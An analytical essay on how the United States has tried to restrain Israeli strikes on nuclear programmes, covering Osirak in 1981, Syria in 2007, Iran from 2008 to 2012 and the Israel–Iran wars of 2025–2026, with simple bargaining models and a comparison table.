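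Fuhrmann also describes about ten pairs of states in which one seriously considered striking the other and then dropped the idea. Egypt, for example, planned to bomb Dimona in 1967. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. So governments that seriously considered a peacetime strike carried it out roughly one time in six, or less often if other abandoned plans remain secret. In at least one case a patron was unhelpful. Libya wanted to hit Dimona in retaliation for the 1981 raid on Iraq and approached the Soviet Union, which showed little interest.

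States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if they had already fought the country with the programme, if that country was highly authoritarian, and if the two had divergent foreign policies. Many practical considerations, such as the likely drawbacks of a strike and its chance of success, were not statistically significant. But only one of the two peacetime strikes took place before 2000, so the analysis relies mainly on wartime raids and abandoned plans. Fuhrmann and Kreps judged in January 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a war directly, and their forecast held until 2025.

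In a companion study of 16 attacks, the same two scholars found that peacetime strikes caused modest delays, and that the successful ones came well before the rival was close to a bomb. Early strikes are also the hardest to justify legally, so a patron that tells its partner to wait until the threat is clear may be asking it to wait until a strike would no longer work.

### Osirak and the warnings that Washington lost

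France was supplying Iraq with the Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, under international safeguards. On 17 July 1980 Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, asked the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, to have President Carter do everything possible to stop further shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq. Lewis warned Washington to expect Israel to act alone within six months, according to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*. In December he urged Begin to show restraint, without success. He also told Ronald Reagan's transition team about the danger, but the new administration either lost his reports or dismissed them. Its talks with Israel on the subject lapsed, and Begin, who thought Reagan was sympathetic, probably took the silence as consent.

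Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Begin told Lewis by telephone that evening. Two days later, in *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, Lewis (1981) tactfully suggested to Secretary of State Alexander Haig that the change of administration had left a gap in "our institutional memory". Pressman found that partners can escape restraint through deception, but Begin had not needed to deceive anybody. Carter's officials had tried persuasion and Reagan's had tried nothing, so the raid is poor evidence of what serious American pressure could have done.

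The aircraft were American, and Israel was allowed to use them only in legitimate self-defence. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to stop all military aid. Haig opposed him, and on 10 June they agreed to delay delivery of four F-16 fighters, according to an Israeli record published by the Wilson Center (1981). On 12 June Reagan approved Haig's plan to condemn the raid harshly but "draw the line on punishment", as the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *The Osirak Air Raid* summarises it. Three days later his national security adviser told him he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken American law.

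On 19 June the United States joined the rest of the UN Security Council in condemning the raid. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* reports that the resolution called for Iraq to receive compensation and for Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under international safeguards. The resolution imposed no sanctions. In mid-July Israel announced that the "misunderstanding" about the raid was over, JTA reported. Reagan then extended the suspension to more aircraft, but by then Haig's conditions for lifting it concerned the fighting in Lebanon, according to JTA's *Haig: Decision on F-16s Based on Objective Reality*.

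Reagan released the aircraft in mid-August, ten weeks after the raid. The Press's *Reagan allows delivery of fighters to Israel* (1981) reports a Palestine Liberation Organisation spokesman saying that nobody had taken the embargo seriously. The Reagan Library's *Official Visit of Prime Minister Begin* (1981) lists the "importance of strategic cooperation" as the first point in Reagan's notes for his meeting with Begin in Washington that September. A year later the American delegation walked out of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, because its members had rejected Israel's credentials. The United States stayed away until February 1983, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, so by then it had done more to defend Israel than to punish it.

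Declassified American documents suggest Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor may have spurred Saddam Hussein to pursue nuclear weapons harder, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). Israeli specialists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* were convinced that without the raid Iraq would have had enough plutonium for weapons by 1990.

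### Syria, where Israel asked America to do it

In the spring of 2007 the head of Mossad, Meir Dagan, showed the White House evidence that Syria was building a reactor to a North Korean design. The Hudson Institute's *Red Light, Green Light* explains that the reactor was a few months from operating, and that bombing it once it held fuel could spread radioactive material into the Euphrates. This time Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted the United States to strike. "George, I'm asking you to bomb the compound," he told President George W. Bush, according to *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'*, TradeArabia's report on Bush's memoir.

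Bush thought the bombing would be militarily easy. But although the CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor, it had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush had also gone to war with Iraq four years earlier over weapons that did not exist. Of his senior advisers, only Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted to bomb the building, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Assad has no atomic bomb, thank Israel*. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, proposed telling the IAEA, demanding immediate inspections and going to the Security Council if Syria refused. Elliott Abrams, in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor*, recalls that Bush agreed with her and telephoned Olmert on 13 July to tell him.

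Olmert replied that Israel would act against the reactor if the Americans would not, according to The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused*. Abrams, then Bush's deputy national security adviser, said in an interview summarised by the Daily Alert that Israel would share no more plans after that call and "would let us know afterward". Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September.

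Rice's plan was a policy substitute, but it could easily have taken longer than the few months before the reactor was due to start. Bush set no penalty for Israel if it rejected the plan. He wrote in his memoir that Olmert had not asked for a green light and that he had not given one. That is literally true, but Olmert had told him what Israel would do, and Bush did not pursue the matter.

The American government said nothing in public for more than seven months after the raid. Olmert had asked for secrecy so that Syria's president would not feel forced to retaliate. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until March 2018, according to Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel's 2007 Bombing of the Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2018). The silence may have prevented a war, and it also meant that Israel faced no penalty. But Bush's refusal gave Israel reason to doubt that the United States would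 ever use force against Iran, as a commentary published by Project Syndicate pointed out. In the earlier example, this doubt corresponds to a lower q.

### Iran, 2008 to 2012

In May 2008 Olmert reportedly asked Bush to approve an attack on Iran's nuclear sites, and Bush refused. The fullest account of what followed is *Restraining an Ally* (2018), which draws on interviews with senior officials of both countries. Israel also asked for several kinds of military equipment that month. It reportedly wanted bunker-busting bombs, and permission to fly over Iraq, whose airspace American forces controlled. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, advised refusing everything, because the weapons would hand "the initiative regarding U.S. vital national interests to a foreign power". In early June Israel held an exercise with more than a hundred aircraft, in which fighters flew 862 nautical miles, about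 the same as the 860 from their base to Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

Instead of a strike, the Americans offered diplomacy, gradually tightening sanctions and joint sabotage, including the Stuxnet cyberattack. This approach held until late 2011, when Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, began to warn that within about nine months Iran's programme would enter a "zone of immunity", in which Israeli bombs could no longer do it serious harm. Leon Panetta, who had succeeded Gates, told Barak that Israel could only give Iran "a black eye", whereas the United States could "deliver the knockout punch" and could wait much longer to do it. Barak did not dispute that the United States could do this, but he doubted that it would, and told President Obama that "we can't be sure our friend will show up".

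Panetta asked for two weeks' notice of any attack, and Barak refused to promise even 24 hours. American agencies watched Israeli air bases, and senior officials took turns visiting Israel because they thought it would not attack while one of them was there or on the way. Daniel Shapiro, the ambassador, recalled, "You buy yourself three weeks at a time." General Martin Dempsey, the top American military officer, said publicly that he did not want to be "complicit" in an Israeli attack. Gary Samore, who advised Obama on the issue, said that stopping Israel became in some ways a more immediate aim than stopping Iran.

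In return for waiting, Israel mainly got sanctions on Iran. In December 2011 the US Senate voted unanimously to penalise dealings with Iran's central bank. The European Union then banned Iranian oil, and Iran's crude exports eventually fell by 60 per cent. Obama's officials had wanted to move more slowly because they feared driving up oil prices. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, thought Obama would have imposed the sanctions even without Israel's threat to strike, but that it might have taken another year or so. The Americans also used the threat to persuade China, Russia and India to cut their dealings with Iran. In March 2012 Obama said that he did not bluff about preventing an Iranian bomb. In September he refused Benjamin Netanyahu's demand for a public red line that would commit him to act.

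That month Barak privately sent word to Obama that he no longer favoured a strike. On 27 September Prime Minister Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that the critical stage would come in the spring or summer of 2013.

### Pressure, weakness or doubts at home?

Israel's limited means are the simplest explanation. Iraq and Syria had each put the core of its programme in a single building, which a few aircraft could destroy. Iran had at least six important sites, and one of them, Fordow, was inside a mountain. An Israeli raid would have delayed Iran's programme only briefly and could have started a war that Israel would need American help to finish. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, thought many in Washington would have concluded that the raid was meant to draw the United States in.

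Israel's leaders were also divided. The heads of its armed forces and intelligence services opposed attacking without the United States. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak said that he and Netanyahu had wanted to strike in 2010, but that the chief of staff would not say the army was ready. He said that two ministers, Moshe Yaalon and Yuval Steinitz, lost their nerve in 2011, and that the timing in 2012 clashed with a joint exercise with American forces. Barak had reason to make himself look resolute, but his account suggests that Israelis stopped the attack in 2010 and 2011.

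Washington had some influence over these doubts. Some of the security chiefs were talking to their American counterparts daily, and Majalla's *Obama and the Persian Dilemma* describes how Obama cultivated them to bypass Netanyahu. In July 2012 American sources told an Israeli newspaper that the chiefs unanimously opposed an Israeli strike. Obama had given Israel's president, Shimon Peres, a medal in June, and by August Peres was saying publicly that Israel could not strike alone. Allison and Feldman's *Why Netanyahu Backed Down* (2012) also gives weight to ties between the two security establishments, along with American reassurance and a clear statement of American interests.

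Israel may also have been less likely to attack than Washington believed. Tamir Pardo, the head of Mossad, had orders in 2011 to be ready for an attack within 15 days, but even then he suspected that Netanyahu was signalling to the Americans. *Restraining an Ally* argues that Netanyahu and Barak deliberately exploited the American fear of entrapment. If so, the United States sped up sanctions to prevent an attack that Israel might never have launched, which is the danger of compensating a partner for waiting.

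Israel attacked the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, which it could destroy alone, but not Iran's, which it could not. American pressure was also much greater over Iran than in 1981 or 2007, so these cases cannot show whether that pressure or Israel's limited capability mattered more. Most likely, American opposition was enough because Israel's own military option was so poor. The American refusal to supply arms in 2008 helped to keep that option poor, whether or not Barak trusted Obama. This would be a narrower success than persuading a partner that could have destroyed its target unaided.

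### The price of ten weeks without new F-16s

In the earlier example, striking was worth 10 to the partner. If each month of delayed aircraft deliveries reduces that gain by 1, a ten-week suspension reduces it by a little over 2, and the patron would have to continue the suspension for ten months to cancel the gain. A partner that expects its patron to relent within weeks can accept the penalty and still gain from the raid.

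A short suspension of deliveries can hurt badly during a war, as Meir knew in October 1973, but after a raid on a reactor that leads to no war, a partner can wait for them to resume. The 1981 suspension may not have been meant to deter Israel. Indian diplomats guessed at the time that it was a gesture to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, who had met Begin three days before the raid and had to deny helping to plan it.

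Reagan could have made the penalty harder to lift by finding that Israel had broken the terms on which it received the aircraft. He avoided doing so because he wanted to be free to restore deliveries, and most patrons would want the same freedom. But a partner can foresee that its patron will want this freedom. In the summer of 2012, according to Barak, a confidant of Netanyahu suggested attacking Iran two weeks before the American election, when Obama would feel "compelled to support Israel's action" or at least to avoid criticising it.

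## How far has the United States held Israel back over Iran since 2025?

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, after threatening to do so for more than a decade. In February 2026 Israel went to war with Iran again, this time with the United States fighting alongside it from the first day. Before, between and after these wars, President Donald Trump asked Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to wait, to hit fewer targets or to call his aircraft back.

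Neither government has opened its archives on these events, so the evidence is what Trump and Netanyahu have said in public and what officials have told reporters anonymously. Israeli officials have an interest in suggesting that Washington approved their plans, and American officials have an interest in suggesting that they were in control.

### A strike put off for talks

Trump knew early on that Israel was considering an attack on Iran. In February 2025 Netanyahu showed him four options: Israel could attack alone, with minimal American help, jointly with the United States, or under American leadership. The list comes from a Washington Post investigation that QOSHE's *Netanyahu, Trump planned Iran strike far in advance, ran deception campaign* (2025) summarises.

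By April Israel had plans for an attack in May that would set back Iran's ability to build a bomb by a year or more. Officials quoted in the New York Times report *Trump Waved Off Planned Israeli Strike on Iranian Nuclear Sites* said almost all of the plans needed American help, both to make the attack succeed and to defend Israel afterwards. Trump could therefore block them by declining to take part. His advisers were divided, and Ynet's *Dramatic report* says that General Michael Kurilla, the American commander for the Middle East, sided with Israel.

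Trump told Netanyahu in Washington that the United States would negotiate directly with Iran instead. An official who was present recalled Trump saying "Let's go for talks", according to TIME's *How Netanyahu Pushed Trump Toward War*, and his team later gave the talks 60 days. An unnamed source in The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* says Netanyahu postponed the attack but remained strongly inclined to carry it out.

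When the story came out in April, Trump denied having waved Israel off and said only that he was "not in a rush", as Legal Insurrection's *NYT* (2025) reports. On 28 May he was more direct, confirming to reporters, including Gambrell, Miller and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press, that he had told Netanyahu a strike would be "inappropriate to do right now". But he added that this was "not a warning" and that his view could change, according to Jewish Insider's *Trump confirms he told Netanyahu last week not to strike Iran* (2025). He had offered a diplomatic alternative with a deadline and, as far as anyone has reported, threatened nothing beyond withholding help. This approach delayed an Israeli strike by a few weeks.

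### Consent or cover?

At the end of May, American intelligence agencies concluded that Netanyahu was planning an imminent attack with or without the United States, according to Ynet's summary of a New York Times report. Israel attacked two weeks later, and people still disagree about whether Trump had agreed to it.

On the day of the attack, an Israeli official told Berman that Trump had known about it since Netanyahu decided to go ahead (*Trump 'played the game together with Israel'*). According to this account, Trump actively helped persuade Iran that no attack was close. The Washington Post reported something similar that December, and Middle East Eye's *US and Israel 'planted' media leaks alleging tensions before Iran attack* highlights the Post's claim that the two governments had fed reporters stories of a rift. If that claim is true, some of the evidence that the United States restrained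 Israel in 2025 is disinformation.

Netanyahu has given a different account. "I did not ask for permission. I simply informed him of our plan," he said in June 2026, according to Fox's (2026) *Netanyahu says informed Trump of Iran strike, didn't seek approval*. Star Tribune's *Shifting views and misdirection* also describes Trump's opposition as real. It says he spent months warning Netanyahu against a strike, but by the morning of 13 June 2025 was marvelling at the operation to his advisers. Doran's commentary *The Ultimate Deception* argues that both leaders had meant what they said.

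These accounts conflict less if Trump changed his mind before the attack. Israeli officials told TIME that he became comfortable with their plans once Iran had let the 60 days run out. His refusal in April would then have been sincere, and his public reluctance in June at least partly a cover. A leader who hears of a plan and does not object comes close to giving a green light, so Netanyahu could truthfully say that he never asked for one. Quandt described a similar change in Johnson's position in 1967, from a red light to a yellow one. But the Israeli official who spoke on 13 June had an obvious reason to make Iran think the United States backed the attack, and Netanyahu was facing an election when he boasted of his independence.

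The United States did not penalize Israel for attacking Iran, whatever Trump had said beforehand. On 22 June 2025 American B-2 bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites. Trump had just said publicly that he might take two weeks to decide whether to strike, and the Air Force had sent other B-2s in another direction as decoys. The United States joined the war within ten days of Israel starting it, although Ehud Barak had told Obama in 2012 that Israel could not be sure of American help.

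### Calling back the aircraft

A ceasefire brokered by Trump took effect on the morning of 24 June. Israel said Iran then fired three missiles, which hurt nobody, and Israel's defence minister ordered an attack on Tehran in response. Israeli jets were on their way when Trump told Israel on social media to bring its pilots home. He also telephoned Netanyahu.

Netanyahu told Trump that he could not cancel the attack completely, a senior Israeli official says in Axios' *Trump successfully pressures Israel to scale back retaliation strike in Iran*. He dropped many of the targets, and Israel hit one radar system outside Tehran. The flight was long enough for new orders to reach the pilots, so Trump still had some warning time after take-off.

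Trump described the outcome as a complete success. In The American Presidency Project's *Remarks on the Situation in Israel and Iran* (2025), he says he told Netanyahu "You've got to turn back the planes" and that Israel "didn't do that raid". Asked whether there should be consequences for breaking the ceasefire, he said no, because neither side had done anything. He had called the planned bombing a "major violation", but nobody has reported that he threatened a penalty. His account left out the radar strike, which made it easier for everyone to stop.

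A commentator in The Forward suggested that Netanyahu needed Trump to look angry. Some Israelis had begun to hope that the war would bring down the Iranian government, and an American order gave Netanyahu an excuse to disappoint them. Golda Meir may have used an American "order" in much the same way in 1973. The commentator's suggestion is a guess about Netanyahu's motives, but if it is right, Trump had less resistance to overcome than his language suggested.

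### The war they started together

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. Netanyahu had spent months trying to persuade Trump to attack, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 27 February, Trump said he had not decided, although he had already ordered the strikes (Ravid, 2026, *Trump to Axios*).

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas, and American fuel prices soared in an election year. Trump soon wanted a quick victory, while Netanyahu was prepared to fight for longer to defeat Iran and its allies, according to Frankel and Madhani (2026), in *Netanyahu and Trump are at odds over the war they started together*.

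In March Israel bombed an important Iranian gas field, and Iran retaliated against Qatar's main gas plant and the Saudi capital. "I told him, 'Don't do that,'" Trump said of Netanyahu. Two unnamed people told Frankel and Madhani, and several officials told the Washington Post, that Washington had known of the plan in advance. Netanyahu may have ignored Trump's objection, or Trump may have let the attack go ahead and disowned it when energy prices rose.

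### Two days in June 2026

After 40 days of fighting, a ceasefire began in early April, and Trump started negotiating with Iran. Israel was still fighting Hezbollah, the armed group Iran backs in Lebanon. On 7 June Israel bombed a Hezbollah target in Beirut despite Trump's warning not to, and Iran fired missiles at Israel for the first time since the ceasefire.

Trump called Netanyahu that evening and asked him not to retaliate. According to Axios' *Behind the scenes*, which relies mostly on unnamed officials from both countries, Trump argued that he would either get a deal within days, which would make Israeli strikes unnecessary, or, if he failed, he might lead an attack on Iran himself. An American official said in Axios' *Trump tells Netanyahu not to strike Iran* that Netanyahu "pseudo agreed" to hold back, but an Israeli source said that Netanyahu had not heard a firm "Don't".

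Israel struck within hours, hitting part of Iran's largest petrochemical plant and targets in Tehran. Trump complained that the Israelis gave notice only when the attack was under way, but said that he "had it limited". An Israeli official confirmed that Netanyahu had discussed the targets with Secretary of State Marco Rubio that night. In leaked remarks reported in *Netanyahu says Trump pressed him to curb Israel’s response to Iranian attacks* (Ettinger, 2026), Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, Israel's chief of staff, told ministers that Israel could have struck harder. So the Americans probably reduced this attack, though nobody has published a list of the targets that Israel dropped.

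On Monday, after more strikes by both sides, Israel prepared its largest attack since April. Netanyahu approved it at about 4.30 pm, and aircraft were getting ready for take-off when Trump phoned again and Netanyahu called it off. Freiberg's *Netanyahu called off major Iran strike* cites Israel's Channel 12 for these details.

Trump told Ravid in an interview that he had warned Netanyahu, "you better be careful, or you will be on your own very soon". Freiberg places the warning in the Sunday call and Axios places it in the Monday one, though both rely on that interview. The date matters because Israel attacked after the Sunday call but cancelled an attack soon after the Monday one. Monday is more likely, because Axios had the interview first-hand and its version fits the Israeli source's memory of a mild Sunday call.

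Israel had other reasons to stop besides the threat. Trump said Iran had sent word that it would cease fire and had asked him to get Israel to do the same. Netanyahu agreed on condition that Iran did not attack again. Israeli military intelligence had already judged that Iran was deliberately limiting its response. American forces had helped shoot down Iranian missiles during those two days, so Israel had not yet been on its own.

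Israeli leaders seem to have cared more about their partnership with the United States than about any particular threat. When Itamar Ben Gvir, the far-right national security minister, called for resisting Trump, Netanyahu reportedly answered, "Why should we pick a fight with him?" Zamir told ministers that Israel could fight Iran alone but that preserving the alliance was one of its goals, partly because the two countries might fight another joint campaign.

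### Kept out in July, urged on in October

The United States and Iran concluded their memorandum in June, an interim agreement that provided for a 60-day ceasefire and further talks. It quickly broke down, and by early July American and Iranian forces were exchanging strikes. Washington wanted Israel to stay out because it feared losing control of the fighting, according to two Israeli sources who spoke to CNN and are cited in Xinhua's *U.S. seeks to keep Israel out of renewed strikes on Iran* (2026). One of them said that Netanyahu "would really want to join".

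American forces later bombed Iran for nearly two weeks without Israel, which was to join only if Iran attacked it directly or Trump asked (Crissy, 2026, *Everything depends on Trump*). Israel had much less reason to attack while the United States was bombing its main enemy. Similarly, in 1991 Washington asked Israel to trust the coalition to hunt for Scuds.

Israel lost some independence in exchange. It learned of one cancelled American attack from Trump's social media post. Trump's rule allowed Israel to retaliate, but Avishay Ben Sasson-Gordis, an Israeli scholar of US-Israel relations, told Crissy that Israel could no longer act alone against a serious threat that was still developing.

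In October the Israeli newspaper Maariv, citing unnamed sources, reported that Washington had pushed Israel to attack Iran alone before the American congressional elections, so that Trump would not bear the political risk, and had then backed down. The Jerusalem Post's *US pushed for lone Israeli Iran operation as midterm elections loom* repeats the story, but the claim comes from a single report and fits poorly with the American attitude in July. If it is true, Trump's opposition to Israeli strikes depended heavily on the political calendar.

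### Waiting for a government

Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority in the election of 27 October 2026, and he stayed on as caretaker prime minister while Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief, tried to form a government. In November Netanyahu pressed Washington to support new strikes, citing Iranian work on chemical weapons. A new war could also have kept him in office by making it harder for his rivals to form a coalition.

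Trump told Ravid on 29 November that Israel should not attack Iran until it was clear who would govern the country. He said he had not approved an Israeli attack and doubted that the chemical threat was imminent. Two American officials told Ravid that this was Trump's genuine view.

The next day officials from two Middle Eastern countries said that Netanyahu had asked for permission to strike that week. They said Israel planned to attack alone but wanted American help against Iran's response, and that the administration discouraged the attack. Associated Press' *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week* (2026) quotes one of the officials as saying that Israel had been "a step away" from attacking. He had worked to prevent the strike, so he may have exaggerated how close Israel came. Netanyahu's office called the story fake news, according to The New Indian Express' *Netanyahu backed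 off from striking Iran after failing to get US support*.

Also on 30 November, a senior American official told Israel's Channel 12 that if Netanyahu attacked without approval, it would be "the end of his relationship with President Trump", according to the Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu criticizes Trump's delay in Iran strike decision*. This is the harshest penalty anyone has reported in these two years, but it came from an unnamed official and Trump could easily disown it. It was also aimed at Netanyahu personally, not at Israel's supply of arms. That might frighten a prime minister who had built his career on his friendship with Trump, but it would matter less to one who expected to lose office unless a war saved him. The Times of Israel's *US official warns unilateral Iran strike would ‘end’ Netanyahu-Trump relationship* adds that some in Washington suspected Netanyahu of being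 deliberately vague, as they thought he had been before Israel's 2025 strike in Doha.

Trump's position softened in the first days of December. *Israel presses Trump to renew major strikes on Iran* (Rosenberg, 2026) summarises a New York Times account from American and Israeli officials, in which Trump learned in late November that Israel might attack without him. The reporter Jonathan Swan said that people who spoke to Trump found his decision on a new American campaign "like a coin flip", according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu pushing Trump to approve military op*. Then, in an interview published on 4 December, Trump said that Israeli strikes "would certainly make sense" once there was a new government, but he did not approve an operation, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says New Israeli Strikes on Iran 'Would Certainly Make Sense'*.

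Trump had asked for a delay, but the reason he gave might not last long. Eisenkot had until the night of 6 December to announce a majority or ask for two more weeks, according to an AFP report in Adevărul's *Israel*. Israel had not attacked by then. People familiar with the discussions told Ynet that Trump's refusal was the main reason a strike was unlikely soon. But Netanyahu had also failed to win over Eisenkot, who told him that the intelligence did not justify an urgent attack and opposed any strike outside an American-led operation.

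### How the episodes compare

None of these Israeli attacks was clearly pre-emptive. Netanyahu said the 2025 war removed an "immediate threat" of thousands of ballistic missiles, but he was describing what Iran would have been able to do, not an attack it was about to launch. In November 2026 Eisenkot said publicly that he saw no "direct and immediate threat", according to World Israel News' *Trump* (2026). Swan reports that many American officials who saw the intelligence on chemical weapons thought Iran did not mean to use them first.

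| Episode | Type of force | What the United States threatened or offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Prevention | No help with the attack; talks with a 60-day limit | Delayed |
| 13 June 2025 | Prevention | No known penalty | Failed, unless Trump had by then agreed |
| 24 June 2025 | Retaliation | Public anger; a ceasefire to preserve | Reduced |
| March 2026, gas field | Part of a joint war | No known penalty | Failed, if Trump really objected |
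| 7 June 2026 | Retaliation | A deal, or a later American-led attack | Reduced |
| 8 June 2026 | Retaliation | Israel might fight alone; Iran would cease fire | Stopped |
| July–August 2026 | Joining American strikes | American forces would do the bombing | Stopped, unless Iran attacked Israel |
| November 2026 | Prevention | No green light; an official's threat to end the relationship | Delayed as of 6 December |

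Trump was most successful at stopping or shrinking Israeli retaliation. By the time he intervened on 24 June 2025 and 8 June 2026, Israel had already hit Iran hard and Iranian missiles were doing little damage, so Netanyahu gave up less by stopping. Trump only delayed preventive attacks, and the first delay ended in war. The table omits the joint war of February 2026 because Trump was not trying to prevent it.

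### Does joining a war weaken the next warning?

A patron that has joined one of its partner's wars may find it harder to threaten the partner with isolation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partner would be worse off by 10 if it attacked alone than if it waited, but better off by 40 if the patron joined in. The patron would impose a penalty k only if it stayed out, since it could hardly punish a partner it was fighting beside. If the partner thinks the patron will join with probability j, attacking is worth

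40j − (1 − j)(10 + k)

compared with waiting. When j is 10 per cent, the partner holds back without any penalty. At 30 per cent the patron needs a penalty of about 7, and at 50 per cent it needs one of 30. In June 2025 Israel attacked after months of American objections and the United States joined in nine days later, which gave Netanyahu a good reason to raise his estimate of j. One American official told Ravid in November 2026 that Netanyahu might be trying to draw Trump back into the war.

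Helping to defend the partner has a similar effect, even if the patron does not join the attack. If American interceptors cut the partner's loss from attacking alone from 10 to 2, a patron with only a 10 per cent chance of joining also needs a small penalty, of about 2.4. This is why Netanyahu's reported request for defensive help in November was important. Trump could refuse it without otherwise punishing Israel, and the refusal would be believable because, according to Swan, the United States was running low on some air-to-air missiles.

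But by joining the attacks on Iran, Trump also made his promises more believable. In 2012, Barak had doubted that the United States would act. By June 2026, Trump had bombed Iran in two wars and could tell Netanyahu that the United States might soon lead another attack. Israel also risked losing a joint campaign if it acted alone, as Zamir's remarks show.

That kind of restraint lasts only as long as the partner thinks the patron is still willing to fight. In June 2026 unnamed Israelis were already worried that Trump would never give them permission to attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli sources fear Trump's green light to attacking Iran might never come*. By the end of November Netanyahu was treating Trump's delay as a decision not to resume the war. To keep Israel waiting, Trump has to keep an American attack plausible, which makes a settlement with Iran harder to reach.

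It also makes Trump's assurances to Iran less useful, though on 8 June 2026 he could still carry messages between the two sides and get both to stop. He had hidden his intentions in February, and perhaps in June 2025 as well, so when he tells Israel in public to wait, Iranian commanders now have reason to suspect a trick and get their missiles ready. Israel may take those preparations as a sign that Iran is about to attack.

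## What happens when the patron cannot see the strike being prepared?

Trump could stop Israel's attack on 8 June 2026 because the aircraft were still on the ground when he phoned. Air raids often give a patron such a chance, because crews have to rehearse a long flight and move bombs at bases that satellites photograph. Drones in the back of a lorry, or explosives inside a pager, leave much less to see. Israel and Ukraine have both used methods like these, and Washington learned what they were doing very late or from the news.

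### Watching a partner's air bases

In 2012 American agencies put more satellites over Israel's air bases and listened to its secret communications. They watched Israeli pilots practise strike missions and learned that Israel was looking for gaps in Iran's air defences, according to Entous in *U.S. Sought to Prevent Israeli Strike on Iran Nuclear Facility*. That summer the satellites picked up clusters of aircraft in what looked like early preparations for an attack. Panetta then showed Barak a secret film of a 30,000-pound bomb destroying a replica of Iran's Fordow plant in an American desert, according to Bachner in *Israel said again mulling raid on Iran*. Because the Americans had seen the preparations, they had time to try to change Israel's mind.

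American officials did not always understand what they saw. When Israeli aircraft entered Iranian airspace in 2012, the officials took the flight for a rehearsal, sent an aircraft carrier to the region and readied attack aircraft. The Wall Street Journal later concluded that they had been mistaken, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel breached Iran airspace in 2012*. Some of the best information came from Israelis. Israeli officials briefed the Pentagon on a plan to land commandos at Fordow in cargo planes, which the Pentagon considered a suicide mission. Netanyahu also accused Meir Dagan, a former head of Mossad, of leaking an attack plan to the CIA in order to disrupt it.

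In October 2024 a leak revealed how closely the United States was still watching Israel. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October, and Israel was preparing to retaliate when two secret American assessments appeared on a pro-Iranian Telegram channel. They described Israeli crews handling air-launched missiles and practising mid-air refuelling, in an exercise about as large as Israel's recent raid on Yemen, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Leaked U.S. intelligence suggests Israel is preparing to strike Iran*. When a reporter asked President Biden whether he knew when Israel would strike and what it would hit, he answered, "Yes and yes." Newsday reported that his officials believed Israel had assured them it would spare nuclear and oil sites, though they told the Associated Press that the pledge was not iron-clad. Israel's raid on 26 October mainly hit air defences and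 missile factories.

Biden could not have learned the targets from satellites alone. One of the leaked documents rated how well each kind of Israeli activity that analysts were monitoring predicted an attack. Only weapons handling and special forces were rated "medium", and everything else was "low", according to Common Dreams' *Leaked US Intel on Iran Attack Plans Also Confirms Israeli Nuclear Weapons*. Biden probably learned the targets from the Israelis, who had a reason to talk because they could not hide that a raid was coming.

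The leak also gave Israel a reason to tell Washington less. A CIA employee, Asif Rahman, leaked the documents, and a judge later sentenced him to 37 months in prison. Prosecutors said the leak may have briefly delayed the Israeli attack, according to The Intercept's *Trump Appointee Wanted to Lock Up CIA Leaker for a Decade* (2025).

Intercepted messages can expose plans that satellites miss. In February 2023, Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, told an officer to prepare mass strikes inside Russia for the first anniversary of the invasion. American officials were secretly following the plan, and two days before the anniversary the CIA reported that Budanov's agency had agreed, "at Washington's request", to postpone strikes on Moscow, according to Washington Post reporting in Stars and Stripes (2023).

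But discovering a hidden operation may not be enough to stop it. In September 2022 explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany. The Wall Street Journal later reported that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had approved the sabotage, and that Dutch intelligence then found out and told the CIA (Democracy Now!, *Zelensky Denies WSJ Report Ukrainian Gov't Approved Plan*, 2024). According to DW's summary of the Journal's report, the CIA objected and Zelenskyy ordered a halt, but his top general, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, went ahead anyway. Zaluzhnyi and Zelenskyy's office deny it. If the story is true, Washington learned of the plan in time and persuaded the president, but the attack still happened. A small team on a rented yacht did not need anything that the president or his patron could easily withhold.

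### A cyberattack instead of an air raid

The Stuxnet computer worm was partly an American attempt to keep Israel from bombing Iran. The programme behind it, Olympic Games, began under President George W. Bush in 2006. The worm made centrifuges at Natanz run at damaging speeds while the control room saw normal readings. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reports that Israel contributed technical skill and intelligence on the plant, but that Washington also brought it in to dissuade it from a strike of its own. The Israelis would hold off only if they believed the sabotage was working, and several officials said the only way to convince them was to involve them in every part of it. Obama told aides that if the programme failed, Israel might attack before sanctions and diplomacy had time to work.

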